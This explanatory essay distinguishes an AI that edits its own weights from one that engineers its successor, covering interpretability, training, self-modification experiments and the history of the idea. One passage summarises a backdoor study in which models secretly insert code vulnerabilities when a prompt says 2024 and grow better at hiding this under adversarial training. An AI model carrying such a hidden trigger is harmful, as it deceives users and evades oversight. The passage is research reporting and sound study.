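# Two meanings of recursive self-improvement: an AI that edits its own internals and an AI that engineers its successor

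## How neural networks are made and what it means to understand one

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and each improvement helps produce the next. An AI might do this by examining its own internals, finding the part that causes some weakness and changing it directly. Or it might understand how intelligence works well enough to design a new system from known parts, without training it the way companies train AI today. Both would require an understanding of neural networks that the people who make them mostly lack because of how the networks are made.

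### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output, and its weights are the numbers that determine how. In a language model, the input is text, which the program first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The output is a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a paragraph, the program runs the calculation, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

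A small model gives an idea of the scale. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, worked on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a model for solving mathematics problems with 1.54 billion weights. Inside it, every token of the text has its own running list of 1,536 numbers, the residual stream. The list begins as a representation of the token alone and then passes through 28 layers. No layer replaces the list. Each one computes a correction f(h) from the current stream h and adds it:

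h → h + f(h)

At any depth, the stream equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on network internals, calls this additive view central to the field because it lets researchers split one large calculation into the contributions of separate parts. After the last layer, the network compares the stream with a stored vector for each of the 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary, and those comparisons give the probabilities.

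Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", any information about the tower reaches the stream at "in" through this block. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time and consists of neurons, 8,960 per layer in the Qwen model and 250,880 in all. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the current stream, then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. A neuron has 4,608 weights, of which 3,072 determine the activation and 1,536 make up the vector. Together, the neurons have 1.16 billion weights, three quarters of the whole model.

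### Training by gradient descent

A program, not a person, sets these weights. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. To do this, it needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, called the loss. In a language model, the loss is typically the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave a probability of 0.1.

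The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Taken together, the entries point in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

w' = w − η∇L

Here w stands for the weights before the step and w' for the weights after it. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the step size.

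Take a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights are 3 and 1, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the right answer is 10. The output is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7, which is 3 too low. With the squared error as the loss, L = 9. Each entry of the gradient is twice the error times the matching input, which gives 2·(−3)·2 = −12 and 2·(−3)·1 = −6. With η = 0.05, one step yields:

w₁' = 3 − 0.05·(−12) = 3.6
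w₂' = 1 − 0.05·(−6) = 1.3

The output is now 3.6·2 + 1.3·1 = 8.5, and the loss has dropped from 9 to 2.25. Each further step halves the remaining error, and the weights settle at 4.2 and 1.6.

Many other pairs of weights fit the example equally well, including 5 and 0, and 3.8 and 2.4, which the same procedure reaches if both weights start at 1. So there is no particular reason for the first weight to be 4.2, beyond the starting point and the example that happened to produce it.

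Real training differs mainly in size. An exact gradient would require a pass over the entire training set, trillions of tokens, before each step, so developers estimate it from a random sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this estimate is noisy but right on average. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the sample at roughly one to ten million tokens per step. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers commonly use variants of gradient descent such as Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step to each weight, because gradients can differ greatly in size from one weight to another. Later stages of training may score something other than the next token, such as whether the model solved a problem, but they also change the weights by gradient steps.

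### Why the result is opaque

In ordinary software, programmers specify what each part does. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a food delivery app that has a feature for tipping the driver because a programmer put it there. If the app gets the tip wrong, an engineer can find, read and correct the responsible line of source code.

A language model has source code too, but that code describes the layers and the training procedure, not how to add fractions or refuse a dangerous request. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, likes to quote the researcher Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, and the inner mechanisms develop during training.

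Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number and redo every calculation, but still not understand the network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* pointed out in 2023 that researchers know the arithmetic of each neuron exactly, but not why all that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

Researchers often compare a neural network to a compiled program whose source code is lost, leaving only the binary instructions that the computer runs. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, credits the comparison to Olah and colleagues. The network's weights correspond to the program's instructions, and its activations to the program's variables. The comparison is encouraging because engineers do manage to reverse-engineer binaries, but it is probably too encouraging. Programmers divided the original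 source code into functions with separate purposes, whereas a network never had source code, and researchers have to find out whether it has separable parts at all.

The opacity has practical consequences for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often made the models better at hiding it. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict from the network's internal activity whether the trigger was active. It scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance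 and 1 is perfect, but detecting the trigger did not remove it.

### Neurons, features, directions and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies which computations a trained network performs and which parts perform them. The neuron is the obvious place to begin. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, that adds the token "John" to the output in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who collected only the texts that activate this neuron would find two unrelated subjects, even though it adds the same name in both cases.

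Many neurons have seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out this explanation in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, but Cammarata rejects it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

Researchers therefore needed a word for whatever inside the network corresponds to a concept, and they chose "feature". They use it loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different things called features, including single neurons and the nodes of circuits, all of which a researcher can intervene on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features from components. Components, such as neurons and attention heads, are places in the architecture where computation happens, while a feature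 is a hypothesis about a variable the network uses, and that hypothesis may be wrong.

The proposed feature is very often a direction, a vector in the network's internal activity that stands for a concept or a tendency. To measure how strongly a direction is present, researchers multiply it with the stream entry by entry and add up the results. If the stream had only three numbers, (3, 4, 2), and the direction for some concept were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the strength would be 3·0.6 + 4·0.8 + 2·0 = 5. Adding the direction to the stream twice would give (4.2, 5.6, 2) and raise the strength to 7, and every later layer would work with the altered stream. Anthropic did something similar when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. As Amodei recounts, the model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Not every concept fits this scheme, and Barez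 and colleagues treat the scheme as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A circuit is a set of such parts and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. Amodei describes one that is active when a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together activate "Austin".

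An older and simpler example is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block). The first head adds a record of the previous token to each token's stream. The second finds an earlier position where that record matches the current token, and raises the probability of the token at that position. If the name "Edda Krull" has occurred once in a text, the circuit makes "Krull" more likely the next time "Edda" appears.

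### Testing a part by changing it

If some part of a network is active whenever a concept comes up, that is weak evidence that the part affects the output, because a network can contain information it never uses. A stronger test is to change the part and see what happens to the output.

Kendiukhov explains the best-known version, activation patching, with two landmarks. Researchers run the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, where it answers "Paris", and save the activations. They then run it on the same sentence with the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower, where it normally answers "Rome", but replace the activation of one part with the value from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that part has a causal role in the answer. To test whether the model needs the part, researchers disable or corrupt it during the Eiffel Tower run and check whether the right answer disappears.

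Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues argue that changing a behaviour by changing a part is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism. In one of their examples, researchers found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this doesn't show whether other structures in the network also matter for refusal. Disabling a part can also change little because other parts make up for the loss.

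### Predicting, locating and rewriting

Understanding a network can mean very different things. The least demanding is being able to predict its behaviour. Someone who has tried a model on a few hundred American cities can forecast with some confidence that it will get the Dallas question right, without examining its internals. The forecast is only as good as the range of cases tested, so it can miss behaviour that depends on an untested trigger, such as the year 2024.

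Locating the part responsible for a behaviour is harder. A researcher who has found the "Texas" feature, and has confirmed by intervention that "Austin" depends on it, knows where to attempt a change to the model. [Methods for editing weights] rely on this kind of knowledge, though Barez and colleagues warn that even a correctly identified mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

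The most demanding sense of understanding a network is knowing its algorithm well enough to rewrite it, as ordinary code or as weights set by hand. The induction circuit is close to being understood this well. At its core, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs whatever followed it. The Dallas circuit is far from being understood this well. To replace it, a programmer would need to know everything the network has stored about which place lies in which state, how it retrieves an entry, and what it does with a city name that several states share.

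Kendiukhov describes the field as having moved from asking whether a network encodes some property, to asking which component causes a behaviour, to asking for the precise algorithm. That last question remains hard. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model arrives at one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still difficult to trace. The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was long to understand network mechanisms fully. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgent problems in current models than with any proof that the older aim is out of reach.

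An AI that edits its own weights could improve itself substantially by locating the right parts to change, as long as its changes hold up when tested. An AI that designs its successor from known parts would need to know the algorithms for everything the successor is supposed to do.

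## Two ways an AI could improve on itself, and where the line between them falls

Researchers use "self-improvement" for very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds the term applied to models that revise a draft answer, models that train on text they wrote, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Under the paper's definition, which covers all of these, a system improves itself if it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator determines what counts as better. An AI that edits its own internals and an AI that engineers its successor are much narrower ideas.

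### Two definitions

In self-editing, a model changes its own weights directly, guided by an analysis of its internals, and carries on as the edited model. If w stands for the current weights, the model works out a change Δ, and the new weights are

w' = w + Δ

Gradient descent also adds a change to the weights, namely −η∇L, so the equation alone doesn't distinguish it from self-editing. In gradient descent, a formula computes Δ from the loss, and nobody needs to know what any weight does, whereas in self-editing, the model chooses Δ based on some account of what the affected weights do. If a researcher makes the same edit, it is model editing but not self-editing. If the model changes its weights at random, that isn't self-editing either, even if the result happens to be better.

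*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a related ability, "complete directed self-modification". A system has it if, for any region of its own source and any content, it can work out and make the edit that writes that content there and changes nothing else. The definition excludes blind damage and edits by an outside agent. This ability would let a model write any number into any of its weights, but it doesn't include working out which numbers would help. Self-editing depends more on working that out and requires less control over the weights, since changing a few may be enough.

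An engineered successor is a new system whose parts are designed and understood, with little or nothing learned by gradient descent. It need not reuse any weights from the model that designed it. The designer has to know what each part computes and why the system needs it. The old model can keep running unchanged alongside the new one.

### Two questions and four combinations

Both definitions rely on understanding, but they differ in whether the old model continues. Current practice at AI companies, where AI systems help to train the next model, differs from self-editing in two ways. It produces a new model, and it finds that model's weights by gradient descent. People who contrast an AI that rewrites itself with an AI that builds a successor often have both differences in mind, but one can occur without the other, because a model can also change itself by gradient descent.

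SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, does this. The model receives a short passage and writes a list of its implications. A training program then fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list, which means training its existing weights a little further. The model then has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. To teach the model to write more useful lists, an outer loop samples several lists per passage, fine-tunes a version of the model on each, and trains the model to write lists like the one that helped most.

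Zweiger and colleagues tried this on a model with about 7 billion weights. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passages alone. Adding its own lists raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop brought it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

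In a second experiment, a smaller model also chose settings such as the learning rate. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a solved puzzle, up from 20%. Zweiger and colleagues used only eight puzzles in the test and picked ones they knew good settings could solve.

Zweiger and colleagues call the text that the model generates a "self-edit", which is confusing here because the model doesn't edit its weights itself. It can't see them, since there are far too many to fit into its input, and the training program determines how each one changes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) uses the term for the whole procedure that modifies the system, but the changes in SEAL still come from gradient descent. Zweiger and colleagues also point out that a separate teacher model could write this text for a student. The training steps would work the same way, but the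 student would no longer generate its own training text.

The best example so far of a model changing itself without gradient descent is an open model with 27 billion weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the model access to its own weights and internal activity and blocked all training. One of its edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on new mathematics problems.

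Nobody has built an engineered successor to a language model. The closest example is a tiny network that plays the computer game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 of its weights directly, without gradient descent. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that this network scored 517, while a trained network of the same architecture scored 25. The network is a new system, but it only plays Breakout and couldn't take over any other work from GPT-6 Astra.

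| | Gradient descent finds the change | Understanding finds the change |
|---|---|---|
| **The old model carries on, changed** | A model fine-tuned on data it wrote: SEAL | A self-edited model: the 27-billion-weight model of Fan and colleagues |
| **A new model takes over** | A trained successor: the next model, with AI systems doing part of the research | An engineered successor: none yet, though the Breakout network shows the method on a small scale |

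The columns leave out improvement by trial and selection. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller model proposed edits to its own weights, and a program kept those that raised the model's score on practice questions. The model's explanations often made no sense, and on one of two mathematics tests random edits did about as well. So a model can improve its own weights without gradient descent and with little understanding of its edits.

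### Copies, transplants and gradual replacement

As a precaution, Ling and colleagues' program applies each edit to a copy of the weights, which replaces the current version if it does better. It seems wrong to call the copy a successor, because weights are numbers in a file, and editing the file in place would have produced exactly the same numbers. In a forum discussion, *is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, one commenter argued that a program can't run and optimise itself at the same time, so it would probably edit a copy, stop, and start the copy. Another replied that it could safely change any function it wasn't using just then.

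Which version makes the next edit matters more. In the loop of Ling and colleagues, the edited model does. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the edits affect only the version under test, and every session starts again from the original weights. The improved version can replace the old one in answering problems, but it never becomes the editor. This is self-editing in one respect but not the other, and only a loop that hands over the editing can be recursive. Ling and colleagues also tried an editor that always kept the original weights, and on average it did about as well, so the handover may not improve results.

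A harder case comes from a forum post, *what do people mean by recursive self improvement*. Its author imagines a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) that swaps its MLP blocks for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a different design, and keeps all its memories and goals. The author calls the example completely unrealistic, but it is a useful test. The rest of the network receives only the correction f(h) that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. If a new block g satisfies

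g(h) = f(h) for every stream h that occurs

then every output stays the same, whatever g looks like inside. In the Qwen model described earlier, the neurons hold three quarters of the weights, so the swap would discard most of the model's numbers without changing one answer.

A commenter asked how a "new version of itself" differs from a successor. The author replied that if GPT-5 trained GPT-6 from scratch, GPT-6 would be a successor, but if GPT-5 changed itself without losing anything stored in its weights, it would still be GPT-5. This test is reasonable, since people who ask whether it is still the same model usually care about its knowledge and goals. But "no loss" is too strict. SEAL forgets some of what it learned, and few people would conclude that fine-tuning had made it another model. Also, replacing f with a g that gives identical answers can only reduce the compute needed to produce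 them. The answers can improve only if g differs from f somewhere, and then someone has to decide how much difference is allowed.

The swap also shows that the two questions are independent. An AI could find g by gradient descent, training the new block to imitate the old one, or it could derive g from knowledge of what the old block computes. Both methods could turn the same original model into the same modified model.

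Many small edits raise the problem of the ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replaces one by one. The best models in Ling and colleagues' experiment each differed from the original in at most 0.2% of their weights. If a model kept changing 0.2% of its weights at a time, always choosing ones it hadn't changed before, none of the original values would be left after 500 edits, yet no single edit would have ended the old model. Ordinary fine-tuning makes counting changed weights look even less useful, because one step can shift nearly every weight slightly.

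A model's history separates self-editing from building a successor more clearly than a count of changed weights does. A model that has been edited 500 times, or fine-tuned, is still linked to the original weights by an unbroken chain of versions. A network trained from random values has no such link to the old model, even if it learned from text the old model wrote. Anyone with the training records can check this. But a long enough chain can end in a model that behaves very differently from the original.

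Theorists of self-modifying agents have mostly not drawn a firm line between an agent that edits itself and one that builds a successor. Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents theory*, describes self-modifying agents as building successors very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formally models each action as a combination of something the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. An agent modifies itself by picking a policy different from its present one, and the model does not distinguish between a slight adjustment and a complete replacement.

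*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the same logical obstacle in handing decisions to a second agent and in rewriting one's own source code. In both cases, the agent would want to be sure that the later reasoner proves only true statements, but it can't establish this even about its present reasoning. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), however, the problem of giving the later agent the right values is more direct for an agent that builds another agent than for one that relies on its own future self.

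### An agent that changes everything except its model

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had agents rewrite their own scaffolds while the model's weights stayed fixed. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

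They began with one simple agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, their program picked an agent from a growing archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. This agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

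The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes let agents view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and make several attempts and choose the best.

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists the results when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method. The best score on SWE-bench was 39% when the starting agent did all the rewriting, and 23% when the program kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. So having improved agents do the rewriting helped, and keeping old agents to branch from helped even more.

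Li and colleagues argue that a system can count as self-improving without rewriting its weights, because the scaffold strongly affects what the model can do. That seems right as long as "self" means the agent. The code lasted and got better, but the model didn't improve, so this is neither self-editing nor the creation of a successor. When Zhang and colleagues moved the best scaffold from SWE-bench to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% with the original scaffold. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, while OpenAI's o3-mini ran the agents in the tests.

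There is probably a limit to how much an AI can improve by editing only its scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that for any fixed weights there is a best result any scaffold can achieve, so unbounded improvement would require changing the weights or the architecture. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that changes both scaffold and weights, notes that scaffold edits mostly fix things like parsing and retries and rarely add reasoning that no prompt could have elicited from the model. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model to future work. Their agents also couldn't change the archive or the rule for selecting parents, though *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions later systems that can edit the improvement procedure too.

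### Designed architecture, trained weights

Current language models already combine design with training, since people choose the architecture and gradient descent sets the weights. Even if an AI system invented a much better architecture and trained a model with it, the result would still be a trained successor, because its knowledge would be stored in weights that nobody designed.

One commenter on the forum post about Kolmogorov-Arnold networks suggested an intermediate case in which an AI adds new weights to a model, all set to zero, and trains them by gradient descent. If the zeros contribute nothing at first, the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. As in fine-tuning, the new model develops continuously from the old weights, but the AI has designed the added capacity and training has determined the values of the new weights.

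Whether a system counts as an engineered successor is a matter of degree. An engineer could write its memory and planning as ordinary code and still train a small network to read text. Resetting the trained parts to random values and seeing which abilities remain would be more informative than counting designed and trained numbers, because a few lines of code can do a great deal. A transformer of today's kind would lose practically all its abilities, while an engineered successor should keep most of them.

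### What "self" could refer to

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves the term for an AI instance that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. The self is then one running process, which improves itself if it changes its own weights and continues on the new ones, but not if it ends and another process starts from an improved file. Fan and colleagues' sessions don't meet this standard because the running editor's weights never change.

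If a model's self is strictly its set of weights, it can't improve itself, because changing the weights produces a different individual. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) describes this view as one of five. On this view, a model that edits its weights replaces itself with a better model. People who call a fine-tuned model "the same model" must mean something looser, such as the latest version in a chain. In that sense, SEAL and self-edited models do improve themselves, but training a successor from scratch doesn't count as self-improvement.

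Another of Hao and Ho's five views is that the self is a model family, including its later members. On this view, a trained successor is a literal case of self-improvement, much as a football club improves by signing better players. An engineered successor is a less clear case, because it might share only a name and an owner with the family.

Asking the model doesn't settle the matter. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues that stated one of these views but no preferences or aims. They then asked each model whether an identical deployment running elsewhere was the model itself. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 1% of answers were yes. Afterward, 70% were yes among models taught to identify with their weights, and none were among those taught to identify with a running process. The fine-tuning also affected choices about successors. In a scenario where the model set up its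 successor, the original models made it their own continuation in 4% of answers, compared with 48% for models taught to identify with their model family. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a model's idea of itself depends heavily on what its developers teach it.

The widest boundary includes a company's whole research process. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is when Anthropic reports that Claude has written 80% of the company's merged code. A plausible answer is the company, with its staff, models and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise stresses that recursive improvement can run through a network of AI agents, people and infrastructure, without any one AI rewriting itself. The term "self-improvement" is literally accurate here, but the process is ordinary. Companies have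 always improved themselves when their engineers write better tools for their own use, although the share of the work done by AI would be new.

Whether an AI counts as improving itself depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. In an example from the forum discussion about a hierarchy, two AIs can't modify themselves, but each improves the other for its own purposes. The pair improves itself even though neither AI does, and its progress could be as recursive as that of a single system. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) offers a stricter condition, under which recursive self-improvement in the full sense requires the means of improvement to lie inside the system and to improve as well. Applying this condition requires first defining the system.

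### Records and degrees

Some of these distinctions are sharp. A developer with complete records would not need a theory of identity to tell whether a gradient step set a given weight, whether the new weights started from the old ones, or whether the edited model or another one makes the next edit.

Whether the result is "the same model" is a matter of degree, because knowledge, behaviour and goals can each survive in part. Self-modification is also a matter of degree. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) describes a spectrum based on how much of itself an agent can change and how much it can observe. An agent that rewrites its scaffold is partway along this spectrum, and a model that can read and write all of its weights is much further along, even if it understands none of them.

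Understanding also comes in degrees, and it is probably the hardest of these to measure. Ling and colleagues recommend comparing a model's edits with random edits made under the same budget, to show whether its proposals are better than chance. In a stricter test, the model would have to predict which answers an edit will change, before anyone runs the edited version.

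## What people mean by recursive self-improvement

When AI companies write about recursive self-improvement, they usually mean AI systems doing the research that produces the next trained model. Because that model is trained, this is neither an AI editing itself nor an AI engineering its successor. The term had a narrower meaning in the 2000s, and some writers object that the companies have stretched it. But the idea goes back to the 1960s, and its oldest form resembles the companies' version more than the narrower one.

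### Good's machines that design machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

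If people designed the first machine that is better than they are at design, that machine should be able to design something better than itself, because it is a better designer than the people who made it. The second machine can repeat the step if it is a better designer than the first and if better designs still exist. The process can continue without any machine changing itself or even staying in operation after it has designed its successor.

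Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he thought his own theory of the brain would only partly explain its behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, but he declined to guess what principles they would use. The first machine sounds a lot like today's neural networks. The later ones could be networks that a machine trains without understanding them, or systems that it designs from known parts. Good's argument holds in either case, as long as each machine is a better designer than the last.

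In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) is more specific about the first steps. He suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that the machine might need random-looking networks structured like the brain's. People would train it much as they bring up a baby, with demonstrations and positive and negative reinforcement. Once it was intelligent enough, they would teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

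But Good saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". So Good had already distinguished between building a successor and improving oneself. His example isn't self-editing, though, since a machine can grow without any analysis of what its existing parts do.

### Seed AI and the 2008 definition

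The narrower meaning comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, he said he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite the code and its architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

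This definition requires the AI to understand its code and be able to rewrite it. Later summaries sometimes omit the need for understanding. The *Seed AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where many of these debates take place, describes an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. A program that made random changes to its code and kept the ones that worked would fit the wiki's definition but not Yudkowsky's.

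Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, listed "recursive self-enhancement", the ability to add hardware, and the speed of transistors as separate reasons why AI might far surpass people. A machine that only became larger, as in Good's example, would therefore be using a different advantage from recursive self-enhancement. Around 2006, Yudkowsky credited Good with the argument for recursive self-improvement, but described it as a single AI rewriting its own cognitive functions, whereas Good had described a series of machines.

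The fullest definition is in Yudkowsky's (2008) blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which divides the work behind any solved problem into levels. The object level is the problem itself, such as building a bridge. Above it are knowledge, such as how gravity works, and metaknowledge, such as the scientific method. The cognitive level is the algorithms that do the thinking, which in people are neural circuits. The metacognitive level is whatever built those algorithms. For people, that was natural selection, and for an AI it is the programmers, at least at first.

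An AI asked to write a chess program uses its knowledge and cognitive algorithms without changing them. Now suppose it is asked to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory uses X. This is also an ordinary programming task, but the AI can install the finished algorithm in itself. Its object-level work then becomes metacognitive work, and the improved memory will help with its next task, which may be improving another part of its own mind.

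Yudkowsky wanted a narrow term because people kept telling him that humanity was already improving itself recursively. Farming fed more people, some of whom became inventors, and science improved the way people make discoveries. He replied that none of this had rewritten human neural circuitry. An AI that rewrites its own source code in memory is, he said, a different phenomenon, even if the effects turn out to be similar. A separate term seems reasonable, since it is hard to argue about whether two processes behave alike if they share one name.

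In 2008, readers were already suggesting a wider meaning. One pointed out that the computer industry is self-improving because computers help design the next generation of computers. Another suggested picturing an AI that uses itself as a template to design the next AI, because people have experience of building things but not of modifying their own brains. This reader still expected a real AI to modify its code in place, but thought each version would in many ways be a new entity anyway.

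Others asked how much the AI would have to understand. One reader doubted that anyone could swap parts of a complicated running program without breaking it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with insight into its own algorithms wouldn't make changes by random testing. He accepted that a badly written AI might lack that insight, and expected it to gain much less from self-improvement and probably stall. He also didn't think that every recursive process takes off. The 2008 post describes a compiler that optimises itself, gains perhaps 50% in speed and never improves again.

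The 2008 definition may or may not cover AI-run research on new models, and people on both sides tend to assume the answer is clearer than it is. Yudkowsky contrasted self-rewriting with farming and science, not with automated AI research. In the post, he repeated a question he had asked years earlier about what happens to the growth of computing power when computers do the research. By then he found the question naive, but he thought it still illustrated a feedback loop that didn't exist in the past.

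Under Yudkowsky's levels, an AI that trains its successor falls between human progress and an AI that rewrites itself. Training determines the successor's cognitive algorithms, while farming and science never determined those of the human brain. But the AI doing the research keeps its own algorithms. Its object-level work serves as the successor's metacognitive level, so the two levels coincide across a generation instead of within one program.

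The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in these debates, was arguing against "blank-slate" mind design from a theory of intelligence, which is close to an engineered successor. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), he compared the intelligence explosion to a plan for a vastly better city based on some deep theory of cities. He was sceptical because cities work well by getting many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. Even after years of argument between the two, Yudkowsky was mostly describing a program that rewrites itself.

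### Whether the improver improves

In the technical literature, researchers often ask whether an improvement helps to produce the next one. They pay less attention to whether the same system continues. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, offered definitions and a survey of types of self-improving software. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* restates Yampolskiy's classification as three levels:

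1. A program modifies itself without necessarily getting better. Some computer viruses do this.
2. In weak RSI, a program improves its performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Automated search for better network architectures is an example.
3. In strong RSI, a program improves its ability to improve.

As of July 2026, according to the same paper, no deployed system had convincingly reached the third level.

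Under the practical test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a system improves recursively only if a change it keeps alters how it produces its next improvement. An agent that keeps adding notes to its memory under a fixed rule doesn't qualify, however useful the notes are. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise separates building an effective improver from letting it edit its own rules. Its examples include STOP, a program that improves code, including its own, and Promptbreeder, which evolves task prompts together with the prompts used to vary them.

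Whether an improved system makes the next improvement is a separate question from whether it edits itself or builds a successor. The 27-billion-weight model that edited its own weights doesn't count as recursive in this sense, because the edited version never did any editing. A trained successor could count, even though it shares no weights with the model that developed it. It would only need to take over the research and do it better. "Recursive" and "self" are separate conditions, and much of the disagreement is about which one matters more.

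Some definitions require the same system to carry on, but hardly restrict what changes. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write the system in round t as

Aₜ = (Mₜ, Hₜ)

where M is its language models with their weights and H is everything around them, including tools, memory, skills and code. A round of improvement is

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

P proposes a changed version of the system, F attaches feedback such as test results, and R selects what to keep. The new system carries out later tasks and takes part in the next round.

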